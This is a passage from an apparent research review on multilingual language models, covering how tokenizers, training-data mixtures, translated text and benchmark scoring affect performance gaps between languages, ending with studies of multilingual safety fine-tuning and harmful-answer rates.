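where $f$ is a smooth trend and the bracket is 1 for strings that got in and 0 for the rest. The jump at the threshold, $\psi$, is the estimated effect of being an entry.

In a 57-million-parameter model trained on English, strings just inside the threshold had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with −10.60 for strings just outside. This jump of 2.88 means that a string was about 17 times as probable when it was a single token. At 850 million parameters, the jump was about 1, so a string was about 2.7 times as probable as a single token. Longer training did not remove the jump. In the small model, it shrank sharply at first and then grew again.

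The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold, which is plausible for a limit fixed in advance. Lesci and colleagues suggest that heavily split languages lose probability in the same way. They may be right, but they tested only English. They also measured each string's probability only where the string occurs. A model that gives a string too much probability everywhere would score well on this measure but predict worse where the string does not occur. The result therefore does not show whether a whole language benefits from having more vocabulary entries.

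### Fifty-four tokenizers and 31 languages

*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, by Clara Meister, Gül Sena Altıntaş and Antoine Bosselut, covers 123 models. The main ones have 1.27 billion parameters and were trained on 9.2 billion tokens of English, 30 other languages, mathematics and code. Measured in bytes, the languages' shares of the pretraining data range from 37% for English and 18% for Russian to less than 0.1% for Tamil and Catalan. All 54 tokenizers have about 128,000 entries, but they differ in the algorithm, the sample text used to build them, and the rules about where a token may begin and end.

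The score is bits per byte on parallel sentences, which is fair between tokenizers within one language but not between languages.

In all 31 languages, the scores varied more across tokenizers than across random seeds. But a tokenizer that suited one language often did not suit another. Meister and colleagues compared the rankings of tokenizers in different languages using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average across pairs of languages was 0.418, so two languages' rankings put a given pair of tokenizers in the same order about 71% of the time. Sixteen of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one language.

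The choice of tokenizer mattered most for languages with little training text. The rank correlation between a language's share of the pretraining data and the spread of its scores across tokenizers was −0.52, or −0.69 without Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which are written without spaces between words. The pattern is probably real, but its cause is unclear. Scores in languages with little training text also vary more between seeds, so some of the extra spread is due to chance. Many of the languages with the smallest shares, such as Tamil, Bengali and Hebrew, also have their own scripts. Whether a language uses the Latin alphabet explained 17% of the variance in the spread, and the logarithm of its share explained 8%. With 31 languages, Meister and colleagues could not separate the effect of script from the effect of training share.

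They also tested what happens when the tokenizer's training text leaves a language out. One tokenizer was trained on English only, and others on 6, 21 or all 31 languages. Every language scored worse under the tokenizers that left it out. The largest gaps were 0.264 bits per byte for Chinese and 0.088 for Korean. The gap tended to be bigger for languages with small pretraining shares, but the correlation was only −0.33 (p = 0.068). Among the 15 languages that exactly two of these tokenizers left out, the correlation was −0.63.

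Part of the penalty comes from the fixed token budget. Models whose tokenizer left out a language trained on less of that language's text (18% less for the median language), and the languages that lost the most text tended to have the largest penalties. Long documents added to the loss, because the training program packed documents into blocks of 2,048 tokens and discarded what did not fit. With the English-only tokenizer, Tamil made up a 41% smaller share of the text the model trained on than of the text the program had sampled.

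Switching from the 6-language tokenizer to the 31-language one improved the scores of 30 languages and changed the English score by less than the variation between random seeds.

### More vocabulary, worse predictions

To give languages with little text more of the vocabulary, Meister and colleagues weighted the 30 languages other than English equally in the tokenizer's sample text. The average score of the 15 languages with the least text got worse in all five versions of this experiment.

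They then reversed the shares, so that the languages with the least pretraining text had the most tokenizer text. Tamil got the largest share, and the new tokenizer cut Tamil words into only 38% as many tokens as before. But the model predicted Tamil less well, with bits per byte rising by 0.267, the largest rise of any language. Lack of text doesn't explain the rise, because this model trained for more steps to make the total amount of text equal, and it got slightly more Tamil than before. Chance doesn't explain it either, since two runs with different seeds never differed by more than 0.017 in any language.

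Longer tokens do mean fewer of them, so the model had fewer Tamil tokens to learn from. When the researchers evened this out, a difference of 0.233 remained. Repetition turned out to matter more. The main models went through their training text two or three times, and new models that never met the same document twice did much less badly:

| Rise in bits per byte with the upside-down shares | Repeated text | Text used once |
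|---|---|---|
| Tamil | +0.267 | +0.139 |
| Bengali | +0.262 | +0.100 |
| Korean | +0.047 | −0.009 |
| Average of all 31 languages | +0.026 | +0.012 |

Without repetition, the languages with the smallest shares generally no longer had the largest rises, though Tamil's was still large. Meister and colleagues suspect that the model memorises the few contexts in which the long tokens occur. They have not shown this, and it fits poorly with their finding that the damage was spread across the vocabulary. Even tokens that were the same string in both vocabularies, and about equally common in training, took 1.61 times as many bits to predict in Tamil. The rarest tokens accounted for at most 14% of the rise.

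These results are compatible with those of Rust and colleagues, whose new models each trained on a single language. A language that makes up less than 0.1% of the training text may have too little text to make use of thousands of extra vocabulary entries. Results for languages outside the training mix also fit this explanation. Four of the tokenizers, which were trained on sample text from a much larger pool of languages, made predictions worse on average for 183 languages absent from the models' own training text.

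Token counts are therefore a poor guide to how well a model has learned a language. A lower premium reduces the bill for Tamil speakers, but here it came with worse predictions. Across the 54 tokenizers, models whose tokenizers needed fewer tokens for a language tended to score better in it. But a fixed token budget also covers more text with such a tokenizer, and after Meister and colleagues adjusted for that, the link was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the calculation. They think several earlier studies linking fewer tokens to better models may have had the same problem.

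### Why "99.4% language" does not mean the language itself

The experiment produced 1,674 scores, one for each tokenizer in each language. "Language identity" accounts for 99.4% of their variance, but this doesn't show that the tokenizer has almost no effect.

In this calculation, language identity is only the label on each group of 54 scores, so differences in the amount of training text, script and byte length count as effects of language. English had more than 600 times as much training text as Catalan, and test sentences average 159 bytes in German and 356 in Bengali.

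Some of the tokenizers' influence is also counted under "language". If all 54 tokenizers split Tamil badly, this lowers every Tamil score, and the calculation can't separate that effect from anything else about Tamil. It attributes to the tokenizer only the differences among these 54, which all have vocabularies of about the same size and were mostly trained on similar text. A more varied set would have received a larger share.

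Variance also makes small effects look smaller, because it squares them. In standard deviations, the remaining 0.6% of the variance means that the typical effect of changing the tokenizer was about 8% as large as the typical difference between languages. Meister and colleagues use the variance figure only as a reason to compare tokenizers within one language at a time, and it is a good one.

### Ready-made tokenizers and altered text

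*TokSuite* compares 14 existing tokenizers, including the ones from GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, by training a new model with each. The models have about a billion parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary, and each trained on about 100 billion tokens of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Models whose vocabularies share a token start with the same initial values for it.

The tests use 40 easy questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers translated them, then made typing errors, left out accents or used the wrong keyboard, as real users often do. The score is the fraction of its original accuracy that a model loses on the altered questions, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25.

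Typing errors and similar noise lowered the models' performance by 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other languages. Writing Chinese questions in Latin letters lowered it by 0.60. *TokSuite* suggests that errors do so much harm because they make the tokenizer split familiar words in unfamiliar places. When the space is missing from the Turkish *gün sayısı* ("number of days"), Llama's tokenizer produces *gü|ns|ay|ısı*, in which neither word is recognisable.

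This can't fully explain the gap between English and the other languages. One of the 14 tokenizers, from Google's ByT5, treats every byte as a token, so a typing error can't change how it splits the rest of the word. The model trained with it still lost 0.14 in English and 0.18 in the other languages. All the models had also trained on more English than anything else, and the alterations differed across languages.

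Most of the tokenizers had similar average losses. TokenMonster, an unusual design with 32,000 entries learned from English alone, had the smallest, 0.17, and the other 13 were between 0.22 and 0.27. When the researchers trained the Llama version with three different seeds, the averages were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, so the order of those 13 means little. TokenMonster's loss was below that range, but its model was also the weakest on the unaltered questions, with 76% correct against an average of 84%, so it had slightly less accuracy to lose.

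The fixed token budget gave these models very different amounts of text, from 100 gigabytes with ByT5's tokenizer to 477 with that of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta. The researchers retrained four of the models on identical text, and the average loss hardly changed. But one of them then needed about 70% more tokens, which made its training run much longer. When tokenizers differ, experimenters can equalise the text or the number of training steps, but not both.

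*TokSuite* also tests released models, and the results support its warning against comparing them directly. The matched model with Qwen 3's tokenizer lost 0.26, while Qwen's own 8-billion-parameter model, which uses the same tokenizer, lost only 0.11. That difference is larger than the range across the 14 matched models.

It also counts against one of the paper's conclusions, that the tokenizer affects robustness more than a model's size or training does. The evidence on size is reasonable. With Llama's tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. But the Qwen result suggests that training can matter a great deal. (Some released models look robust for a worse reason. A model that is already close to guessing on the unaltered questions has almost nothing to lose, and *TokSuite* leaves out the clearest cases.)

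### Small models and simple tests

All of these experiments used small models, and large ones may respond differently. Nearly half of the parameters in Meister and colleagues' main models belong to the vocabulary. The fraction is usually far smaller in a large model, because the rest of the model grows much faster than the vocabulary. The effect Lesci and colleagues measured shrank between 57 million and 340 million parameters but was about the same at 850 million, so it may not disappear in larger models.

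Better predictions may not lead to better answers. Meister and colleagues also tested their models on reasoning and reading comprehension, but on several of the tests the models scored close to chance whichever tokenizer they had. A model's accuracy was unrelated to its average bits per byte on questions from *TokSuite*, and only weakly related to it on a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

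The experiments also can't explain differences in refusals, because they used pretrained models without safety tuning. A model might apply what it learned from English safety examples less reliably to text split into small fragments, but testing that requires a model that has learned to refuse. Changing the tokenizer also doesn't fix the shortage of data. The text that Meister and colleagues assembled for their main models contained about 9,200 megabytes of English and 17 megabytes of Tamil.

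## Training runs that vary or equalise each language's data

A model would probably do worse in Tamil than in English whatever its tokenizer, because it has little Tamil text to learn from. To measure how much of this kind of gap comes from the data, researchers either vary the amount of text in each language or train models on the same content in different languages. So far, the absolute amount of text in a language seems to matter more than its share of the training mixture. Training on the same content in two languages narrows the gap between them considerably, but a difference of a few points usually remains.

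### Share and amount

A developer with a fixed training budget can't raise the share of English without removing text in other languages. If the model then gets worse at Swahili, the cause may be too little Swahili text, or the extra English may have taken up capacity the model needed for Swahili. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on web text in 30 languages. They separated the two explanations by varying the share of English in two ways.

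In one set of runs, every model trained on 100 billion tokens, and the share of English varied from 0 to 100% across models. The researchers measured loss, the average surprisal per token on text kept out of training. All the models used the same tokenizer, so their losses can be compared fairly within a language. Loss in the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, and rose from 50% upwards.

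In the other set, every model got the same 90 billion tokens of non-English text, and the researchers added English on top, up to a total of 225 billion tokens. At that total, English made up 60% of the data, but the model did about as well in the other languages as models with less English. The model with 60% English in the first set had only 40 billion tokens for all the other languages together. Its weaker results in those languages therefore came mainly from the smaller amount of non-English text, not the share of English.

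A language's percentage of the training data is hard to interpret without the total. Swahili's 0.01% share of Common Crawl would be 1 billion tokens in a collection of 10 trillion tokens, but only 10 million in a collection of 100 billion.

The models with added English also trained for much longer, which could have offset some harm from the English. The published losses are weighted averages over the non-English languages, so they could hide a serious decline in one small language. The benchmark results are also less clear than the losses. Even with a fixed total and at least 50% English, the average score in the other languages did not fall, so a model of this size can get measurably worse at predicting a language without getting worse at answering questions in it.

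The other languages could lose 40% of their text with surprisingly little effect, possibly because the models learned something from English text that also helped in those languages.

### How one language helps or hinders another

Researchers call this kind of benefit **transfer**. Its opposite, **interference**, occurs when training on one language makes a model worse at another. The largest study of both, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), covers 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, on web text in over 400 languages.

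To measure how much a source language helps a target language, they first trained a model on the target alone for $d$ = 42 billion tokens and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on equal parts of the two languages and counted the tokens, $d_{\text{bi}}$, that it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{2d-d_{\text{bi}}}{d}$$

The score is 0 if the source language makes no difference. The bilingual model then needs twice as many tokens as a model trained only on the target language, because only half of its tokens are in that language. The score is 1 if a source token helps as much as a target token. At a score of −0.5, the bilingual model needed 2.5 times as many tokens in total, and so 25% more target-language text than the monolingual model.

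English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages, followed by French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Pairs of languages that share a script had an average score of −0.23, against −0.39 for pairs that don't. Both averages are negative, so the typical pair interfered slightly. Help was not generally mutual. The correlation between the scores in the two directions was only −0.11 across all pairs, although closely related pairs such as French and Spanish tended to help each other about equally. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest of the 1,444 scores from other training results, so the averages are more reliable than any single pair's score.

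Script is another confound. Even with equal amounts of training text, Swahili could benefit more than Hindi from training on other languages, because it shares an alphabet with English, French and Spanish, the three most helpful sources. Longpre and colleagues suggest that shared tokens are a main reason why a common script helps, in which case the tokenizer also influences transfer.

Shared ancestry between languages mattered less in experiments by Foroutan and colleagues. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on a group of mostly Slavic languages and on a group written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or both as the dominant language. English and Russian were equally useful until the dominant language made up more than half of the data. From 60% upwards, when the smaller languages had very little text, Russian was slightly better. Using English and Russian together gave the lowest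 loss in both groups.

Longpre and colleagues put transfer into a formula that predicts a model's loss in a target language:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The researchers estimate $E$, $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the training runs. The new part is $D_{\text{eff}}$, the effective amount of data:

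$$D_{\text{eff}}=S(D_t)+\sum_i\tau_i\,S(D_i)+\tau_{\text{other}}\,S(D_{\text{other}})$$

$D_t$ is the number of tokens in the target language. Three other languages, the ones that most often appeared alongside the target in training, each have a weight $\tau_i$, which is the value of one of their tokens compared with a target token. All remaining languages share a single weight. The function $S$ discounts repeated text. If a language has $U$ different tokens of text, they count in full the first time the model sees them. After that,

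$$S(D)=U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

Each further pass adds less, and the total cannot exceed $U(1+1/\lambda)$, however long training lasts. Low-resource languages approach this limit early. In the collection that Longpre and colleagues used, Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English, and their results for Hindi and Swahili show diminishing gains from repetition.

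When tested on language mixtures not used to fit it, a version of the formula that counted only target-language tokens explained 64% of the variance in loss. Adding all other languages as a single group raised this to 66%, and giving the three main ones their own weights raised it to 82%. For the largest models, the target-only version predicted loss less accurately than guessing the average would have. So even if a developer published the number of Swahili tokens, it would not be enough to predict how well a multilingual model learns Swahili.

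Transfer is most valuable when a language has little text. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on a single language with models that started from a multilingual one and then trained on the same language. The models with the multilingual start were better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and few languages have that much text.

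When each language had its own model and vocabulary, the scaling curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili were nearly parallel, so extra text and extra parameters helped about equally in all six. This counts against the idea that some of these languages respond to data in a fundamentally different way. One language could still be harder than another by a constant amount, because parallel curves can be at different heights.

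### More languages in a model of the same size

A model has a limited number of parameters, and every additional language needs some of them. Researchers call the resulting decline the "curse of multilinguality". For a model that trains on equal amounts of $K$ languages, Longpre and colleagues estimate the loss in each language as

$$L=L_\infty+A\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}}+B\frac{K^{\psi}}{D_t^{\beta}}$$

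The estimated exponents on the number of languages are $\phi=0.11$ for the capacity term and $\psi=-0.04$ for the data term. The positive $\phi$ means that adding languages strains the model's capacity, and the negative $\psi$ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because it benefits from the others. If the number of languages quadruples while the model's size and the text per language stay the same, the capacity term rises by 16% and the data term falls by 5%.

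A developer who wants to quadruple the number of languages without reducing performance in any of them would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would have 32% less text than before, and computation would grow by a factor of about 3.8. These figures assume that every language has enough text for an equal share without repetition, but most low-resource languages do not.

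Foroutan and colleagues found that adding languages did much less harm. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and increased the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and performance on the languages already in the mixture did not get worse either.

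The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Foroutan and colleagues added languages in order of size, so under natural proportions the later ones added very little text, and the model had hardly more to learn. They also tried giving small languages more weight by raising each language's natural share to the power 1/3.3, so that a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets only about 8 times as many tokens. This method is called temperature sampling, but it applies to the training data and not to the model's answers. With it, the English loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the loss in other languages rose by up to about 0.1. Adding languages therefore does raise the loss if they get a substantial share of the training.

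Part of that rise in languages other than English comes from having less text, because the total stayed at 100 billion tokens. English always had 40 billion, so its small rise must have another cause. Foroutan and colleagues point to limited capacity and to noisy text in the smallest languages, but their experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

One of their results shows the risk of relying on loss alone. With 25 languages, the English loss was almost the same under both sampling methods, but the average English benchmark score was 50.1% with natural proportions and 43.2% with temperature sampling. They attribute this difference to transfer from related languages such as German and French, which had more text under natural proportions. But such transfer should also have lowered the English loss, and it did not.

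### Is inflection to blame?

In *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?*, Cotterell and colleagues (2018) compared models of 21 languages on parallel text, so the content was the same in each language. Shani and colleagues report that the models did worse in languages with rich inflection, where words change form to mark things like case, tense and person. Most of this effect went away when Cotterell and colleagues replaced every word with its dictionary form.

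Removing the endings also gives the model less to predict, so this result does not by itself show that inflection causes the difficulty. Finnish would get easier in this test even if its endings were no harder to learn than English prepositions, which the procedure leaves in place.

The pattern also failed to hold up in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (Mielke et al., 2019), which covered a larger sample of 69 languages. According to Shani and colleagues, Mielke's team found that the number of different word forms in a text could predict difficulty better than grammatical features did. This doesn't entirely rule out inflection as a cause, since a language with many endings will also have many different word forms.

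The disadvantage of languages with complex words disappeared when Arnett and Bergen scaled the training data by byte premium, so unequal amounts of content may explain much of the pattern. Shani and colleagues say more cautiously that complexity becomes a much weaker predictor when tokenization or the amount of data is controlled for. *Apples to Apples?* lists Arnett and Bergen's study among those that compare languages by perplexity, which may have favoured languages with long, complex words because tokenizers often split them more. Their finding would be more convincing if it also held for sentence-level surprisal.

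*Goldfish* (2024) applied the same correction on a much larger scale, with 1,154 small models for 350 languages. Each model learned a single language from 5 megabytes, 10 megabytes, 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text, adjusted for byte premium. The adjustment equalises the amount of content, but the text came from existing multilingual collections, so one language may still have had more news and another more religious writing.

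Training on translations removes that difference. Yang, Arnett and Wilcox (2026) did this for ten languages, producing the 50 small models that *Apples to Apples?* used to test its metrics. The English models learned from 19.1 million words and the Finnish ones from 12.0 million, although the sentences had the same meanings. Matching the number of words would have given Finnish 59% more sentences. Each model learned only one language, so transfer and interference between languages could not affect the results.

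In *Apples to Apples?*, the models predicted English better than German in every set of translations tested. The amount of training text can't explain this, because the models were trained on the same sentences in both languages. Translators' habits might explain it, and German may also put more information into a sentence, for instance by marking the gender of nouns. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges that total surprisal reflects both how well a model has learned a language and how much information the language puts into the text.

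### The same text in English and Spanish

Yang and colleagues' models were too small to answer questions. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained larger models on matched text and tested them on ordinary benchmarks. They used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS to translate about 120 billion tokens of English educational web pages into Spanish, then trained separate English and Spanish models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 60, 80 and 120 billion tokens.

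They also trained models without some of these controls, so it is possible to see what each one changed. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, and ARC-Easy consists of school science questions. Each model took the tests in its own language. These are the percentages of correct answers for the 1-billion-parameter models:

| | HellaSwag: English | Spanish | Gap | ARC-Easy: English | Spanish | Gap |
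|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama tokenizer, different texts | 57.7 | 52.7 | 5.0 | 67.6 | 53.3 | 14.3 |
| Own tokenizers, different texts | 58.9 | 56.6 | 2.3 | 66.8 | 55.8 | 11.0 |
| Own tokenizers, same text | 58.6 | 56.3 | 2.3 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 5.9 |

(For the middle row, Janeiro and colleagues give gaps of 1.1 and 11.8, because they compare the new Spanish model with the English model that still had Llama's tokenizer.)

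Replacing Llama's tokenizer with one made for Spanish raised the Spanish score on HellaSwag by almost four points. Some of this gain may come from training on more text. Llama's tokenizer fits at most 3.8 characters of Spanish into a token, while the Spanish tokenizer fits about 5.1. Both models were trained on 60 billion tokens, so the model with the Spanish tokenizer was trained on at least a third more Spanish text.

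Using the same text in both languages did not change the HellaSwag gap but almost halved the ARC-Easy gap. This is likely because the English collection favours educational pages, which should help with science questions, and the original Spanish collection may have had fewer of them. Counting tokens or bytes would not have revealed this difference in content.

Larger models did not close the rest of the gap. On the same text, the Spanish models with 3 billion parameters trailed by 4.0 points on HellaSwag and 4.1 on ARC-Easy, and those with 8 billion trailed by 3.9 and 3.8.

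### What could explain the remaining gap

Janeiro and colleagues describe the English and Spanish models as having "identical knowledge" and conclude that any gap must come from the tests. But training two models on the same content gives them only the same opportunity to learn. If Spanish were harder for this kind of model, the Spanish model would learn less from the same pages, which would produce a gap like the one they found. They have some separate evidence that the tests are at fault, which their conclusion needs.

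In these tests, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, instead of asking the model to choose a letter. A model can therefore lose a point because the correct answer is worded unusually. The Spanish questions also came with the English labels "Question" and "Answer".

Janeiro and colleagues corrected these problems one at a time. They replaced the labels with Spanish ones, then added five solved examples. Finally, they applied their own method, ParaEval, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 writes up to five rewordings of every answer, right or wrong, and each answer gets the score of its most probable version. The table shows how far the Spanish 1-billion-parameter model was behind on ARC-Easy after each step:

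| | Gap by total probability | Gap by probability per character |
|---|---|---|
| English labels | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Spanish labels | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Five examples added | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Rewordings added | −0.3 | 2.5 |

The gap disappears when answers are scored by total probability, but 2.5 points remain when they are scored by probability per character, which the earlier table also used. The paper's main results use total probability, which favours short answers. The instructions to Claude ask for a short version of every answer, so the rewordings may partly replace a comparison between full answers with one between brief phrases.

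The rewordings also reduced the gap on other tests. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, it fell from 3.4 to 0.4 points for the models with 8 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, the rewordings lowered the scores of both 1-billion-parameter models, from 44.4 to 41.3% for English and from 43.6 to 41.5% for Spanish. (These scores are lower than in the earlier table because they use total probability.) The rewordings don't seem to have shrunk the gap simply by making the test worse at distinguishing between models, since the English score still rose by about 10 points between the smallest model and the largest, as it had with the original answers.

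The ARC-Easy gap grew to 4.8 points when Janeiro and colleagues averaged over all versions of an answer instead of taking the most probable one. They argue that the average measures whether a model can handle every wording, while the maximum measures whether it has learned the fact. That distinction is reasonable, but people who use a model in Spanish can't choose the wording it rates most probable, so the average may be closer to the gap they experience.

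**Translated training text.** The Spanish model was trained on machine-translated text, and the English model on text that people had mostly written in English. To test the effect, Janeiro and colleagues trained another English model on text translated from English into Spanish and back. On the original English tests, it scored 2.3 points lower than the ordinary English model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 points lower on HellaSwag. With the same scoring, the Spanish model scored 2.3 and 0.8 points lower than the ordinary English model. Translating the training text can therefore produce a gap of this size even when the language stays the same.

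The comparison is inexact because the English text was translated twice and the Spanish text only once, and because the Spanish model took a translated test. The Spanish text may also lack a few facts. Three language models rated the completeness of the Spanish translations at 4.4 out of 5 on average and found some minor omissions.

Models can do better when trained on translated text than on text originally in the target language. Idahl and colleagues (2026) translated 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 European languages. Models trained on the translations needed about 72% fewer tokens to match the final score of models trained on text collected in those languages. Janeiro and colleagues' Spanish model also did better on ARC-Easy when they replaced its original Spanish text with translations. In both cases the English source was of high quality, which may have outweighed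 any harm from translation.

When Janeiro and colleagues translated HellaSwag into Spanish and back, their English-only models lost 1.5, 2.4 and 3.7 points, with larger losses for larger models. These losses are close to the Spanish models' gaps of 2.3, 4.0 and 3.9 points, though the English models here used Llama's tokenizer, so the figures are only roughly comparable. On ARC-Easy, the same procedure lowered scores by at most 1.3 points, much less than the gap.

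The same number of tokens may hold less content in Spanish than in English. The two tokenizers fit almost the same number of characters into a token, but Spanish translations are often longer. By the paper's count, the Spanish ARC-Easy has 16% more tokens than the English one, and the Spanish HellaSwag has 2% more. If Spanish training text is longer by the same proportion as ARC-Easy, 60 billion tokens would cover about 14% less content in Spanish.

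Tests in which models write their own answers offer little support for the possibility that Spanish is slightly harder for these models to learn. On a version of ARC-Easy with written answers, the 1-billion-parameter models scored 33.1% in English and 33.2% in Spanish. When the researchers accepted more versions of the correct answer on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the gap between the languages vanished at 1 billion parameters, and the larger models scored slightly higher in Spanish.

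TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, is the main exception. English led by 4.4, 6.6 and 2.2 points at the three sizes, even with more accepted answers. The gap fell below 2 points when three language models judged the answers instead of an exact-match check. The remaining gap could reflect poorly translated names or facts.

These results are for one language, which shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English. They show that tokenizers, training text and tests can account for several points of a gap, but the same may not hold for Finnish or Swahili.

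### Design choices and what is left over

Shani and colleagues' survey attributes performance gaps between languages to tokenizers and encodings that split some languages into long sequences, unequal amounts of training data, and interference between languages that share a model. They conclude that the gaps rarely reflect a language's inherent difficulty. The experiments in this section support much of this. Foroutan and colleagues changed the results for 29 languages by varying only how much text each language got, and Janeiro and colleagues reduced a gap from 14 points to 6 by replacing the tokenizers and the text.

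When a gap between languages shrinks under fairer conditions, this shows only that design accounts for the part that disappeared. Shani and colleagues often cite the shrinking as a sign that the difficulty lies in the design, but some of the gap may remain even under perfectly fair conditions. Some of the comparisons they rely on also use scores per character or byte, which have their own biases.

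A difference between languages could plausibly remain even with equal content. According to the survey, rich inflection spreads the training text over many word forms, so a model sees each form less often. In Yang and colleagues' data, an English noun has a singular and a plural, while a Finnish noun can appear in over a dozen cases. If a model learns each form partly from scratch, it will need more Finnish sentences to learn the same noun. A tokenizer that separates word endings could help, and Shani and colleagues cite experiments in which such tokenizers narrowed the gap.

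Whether this is a property of Finnish or a flaw in the model depends partly on how those terms are defined. Shani and colleagues describe an effect of word structure that is harmful with one tokenizer or training budget and almost absent with another. This account fits the evidence better than their broader claim that difficulty stems from modelling choices.

Each remaining gap has at least one other plausible explanation, so none of them shows that a language is inherently harder. Most are also small compared with the gaps in ordinary products, so better text and a better tokenizer are the obvious places to start for a developer who wants to improve a model's Spanish. This argument is weaker for languages with very little text. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that most of the studies they reviewed used existing models and standard tests, in which such languages are rare.

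## Fine-tuning experiments on which languages receive safety training

Models learn to refuse mostly through safety tuning, which the pretraining experiments left out. Most safety examples are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, 113 of which were only in English.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers more often in Hausa than in English. One explanation is **missing examples**: the developer never showed the model which Hausa requests to decline. The rival explanation is **thin pretraining**: the model has seen so little Hausa that it doesn't connect a Hausa request with the English ones it learned to decline. These explanations predict different results when a developer adds safety examples:

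| Examples added in | If examples were missing | If pretraining was thin |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | Hausa improves about as much as English did | Hausa improves little |
| English only | Other languages hardly improve | Spanish improves, but Hausa hardly does |

Both explanations could be partly true. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists both as causes. The difference matters because a developer can translate a few thousand safety examples cheaply but may be unable to find much more Hausa text.

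### Adding examples in the weaker language

An early test came from Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*. They started with Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, in a 7-billion-parameter version without safety tuning. They translated an English set of safety examples into nine languages and trained the model on all ten versions together. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. GPT-4 then judged the model's answers to harmful requests. These are the percentages of harmful answers before and after training:

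| Training | High-resource | Fall | Low-resource | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 77.4 → 57.4 | 20.0 | 80.4 → 70.6 | 9.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.4 → 66.0 | 11.4 | 80.4 → 78.0 | 2.4 |
| Meta's own chat version | 77.4 → 35.6 | 41.8 | 80.4 → 57.0 | 23.4 |

(The paper prints falls for the high-resource languages that are 3 points larger, but they don't match its own before-and-after figures.)

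With supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, the low-resource languages improved by about half as much as the high-resource ones. The gap between the groups therefore grew from 3.0 to 13.2 points, even though both groups had the same number of examples. When Shen and colleagues tuned the model on a single low-resource language, it did not improve even in that language. They concluded that the bottleneck is pretraining.

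The results fit that conclusion, but poor translations could also have produced them. NLLB-1.3B, a fairly small translation model, translated the safety examples, and it probably does worse in Kamba or Igbo than in Spanish. The examples may therefore differ in quality even though each language has the same number. If a translation garbles a polite refusal, the model has nothing useful to imitate, however much Igbo was in its training data.

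The same problem affects the reinforcement-learning runs, in which a separate "reward model" learned to score answers and Llama 2 learned to produce answers with higher scores. The reward model identified the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. Shen and colleagues attribute this to limited pretraining in those languages, but the reward model had also learned from the translated examples.

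Another experiment repeated the supervised tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pretraining, to try to test the role of pretraining. The rate of harmful answers was 2.4 points lower than with the ordinary Llama 2 in both high-resource and low-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. If too little pretraining text in the low-resource languages had caused the gap, the additional pretraining should have helped those languages more, unless it included very little text in them.

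The percentages also leave out answers that missed the point of the request. Only 28% of the tuned model's answers in low-resource languages and 38% in high-resource ones were on topic.

Meta's chat version improved by 23.4 points in low-resource languages such as Hausa and Igbo, more than twice as much as the model that Shen and colleagues tuned on a modest set of examples translated into those languages. Meta probably used far more safety examples, but it hasn't disclosed which languages they were in.

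Later work supports the suspicion about translation quality. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 translated and filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Hindi has far more text available than Kamba, so bad translations may do even more damage in Kamba.

Translated examples can also work well in low-resource languages, at least for tasks other than safety. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned newer models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, on mathematical word problems or on calling software tools, in 220 training runs with different mixtures of one to ten languages. Every language in a mixture had the same number of examples with the same content, so adding Swahili didn't reduce the amount of English.

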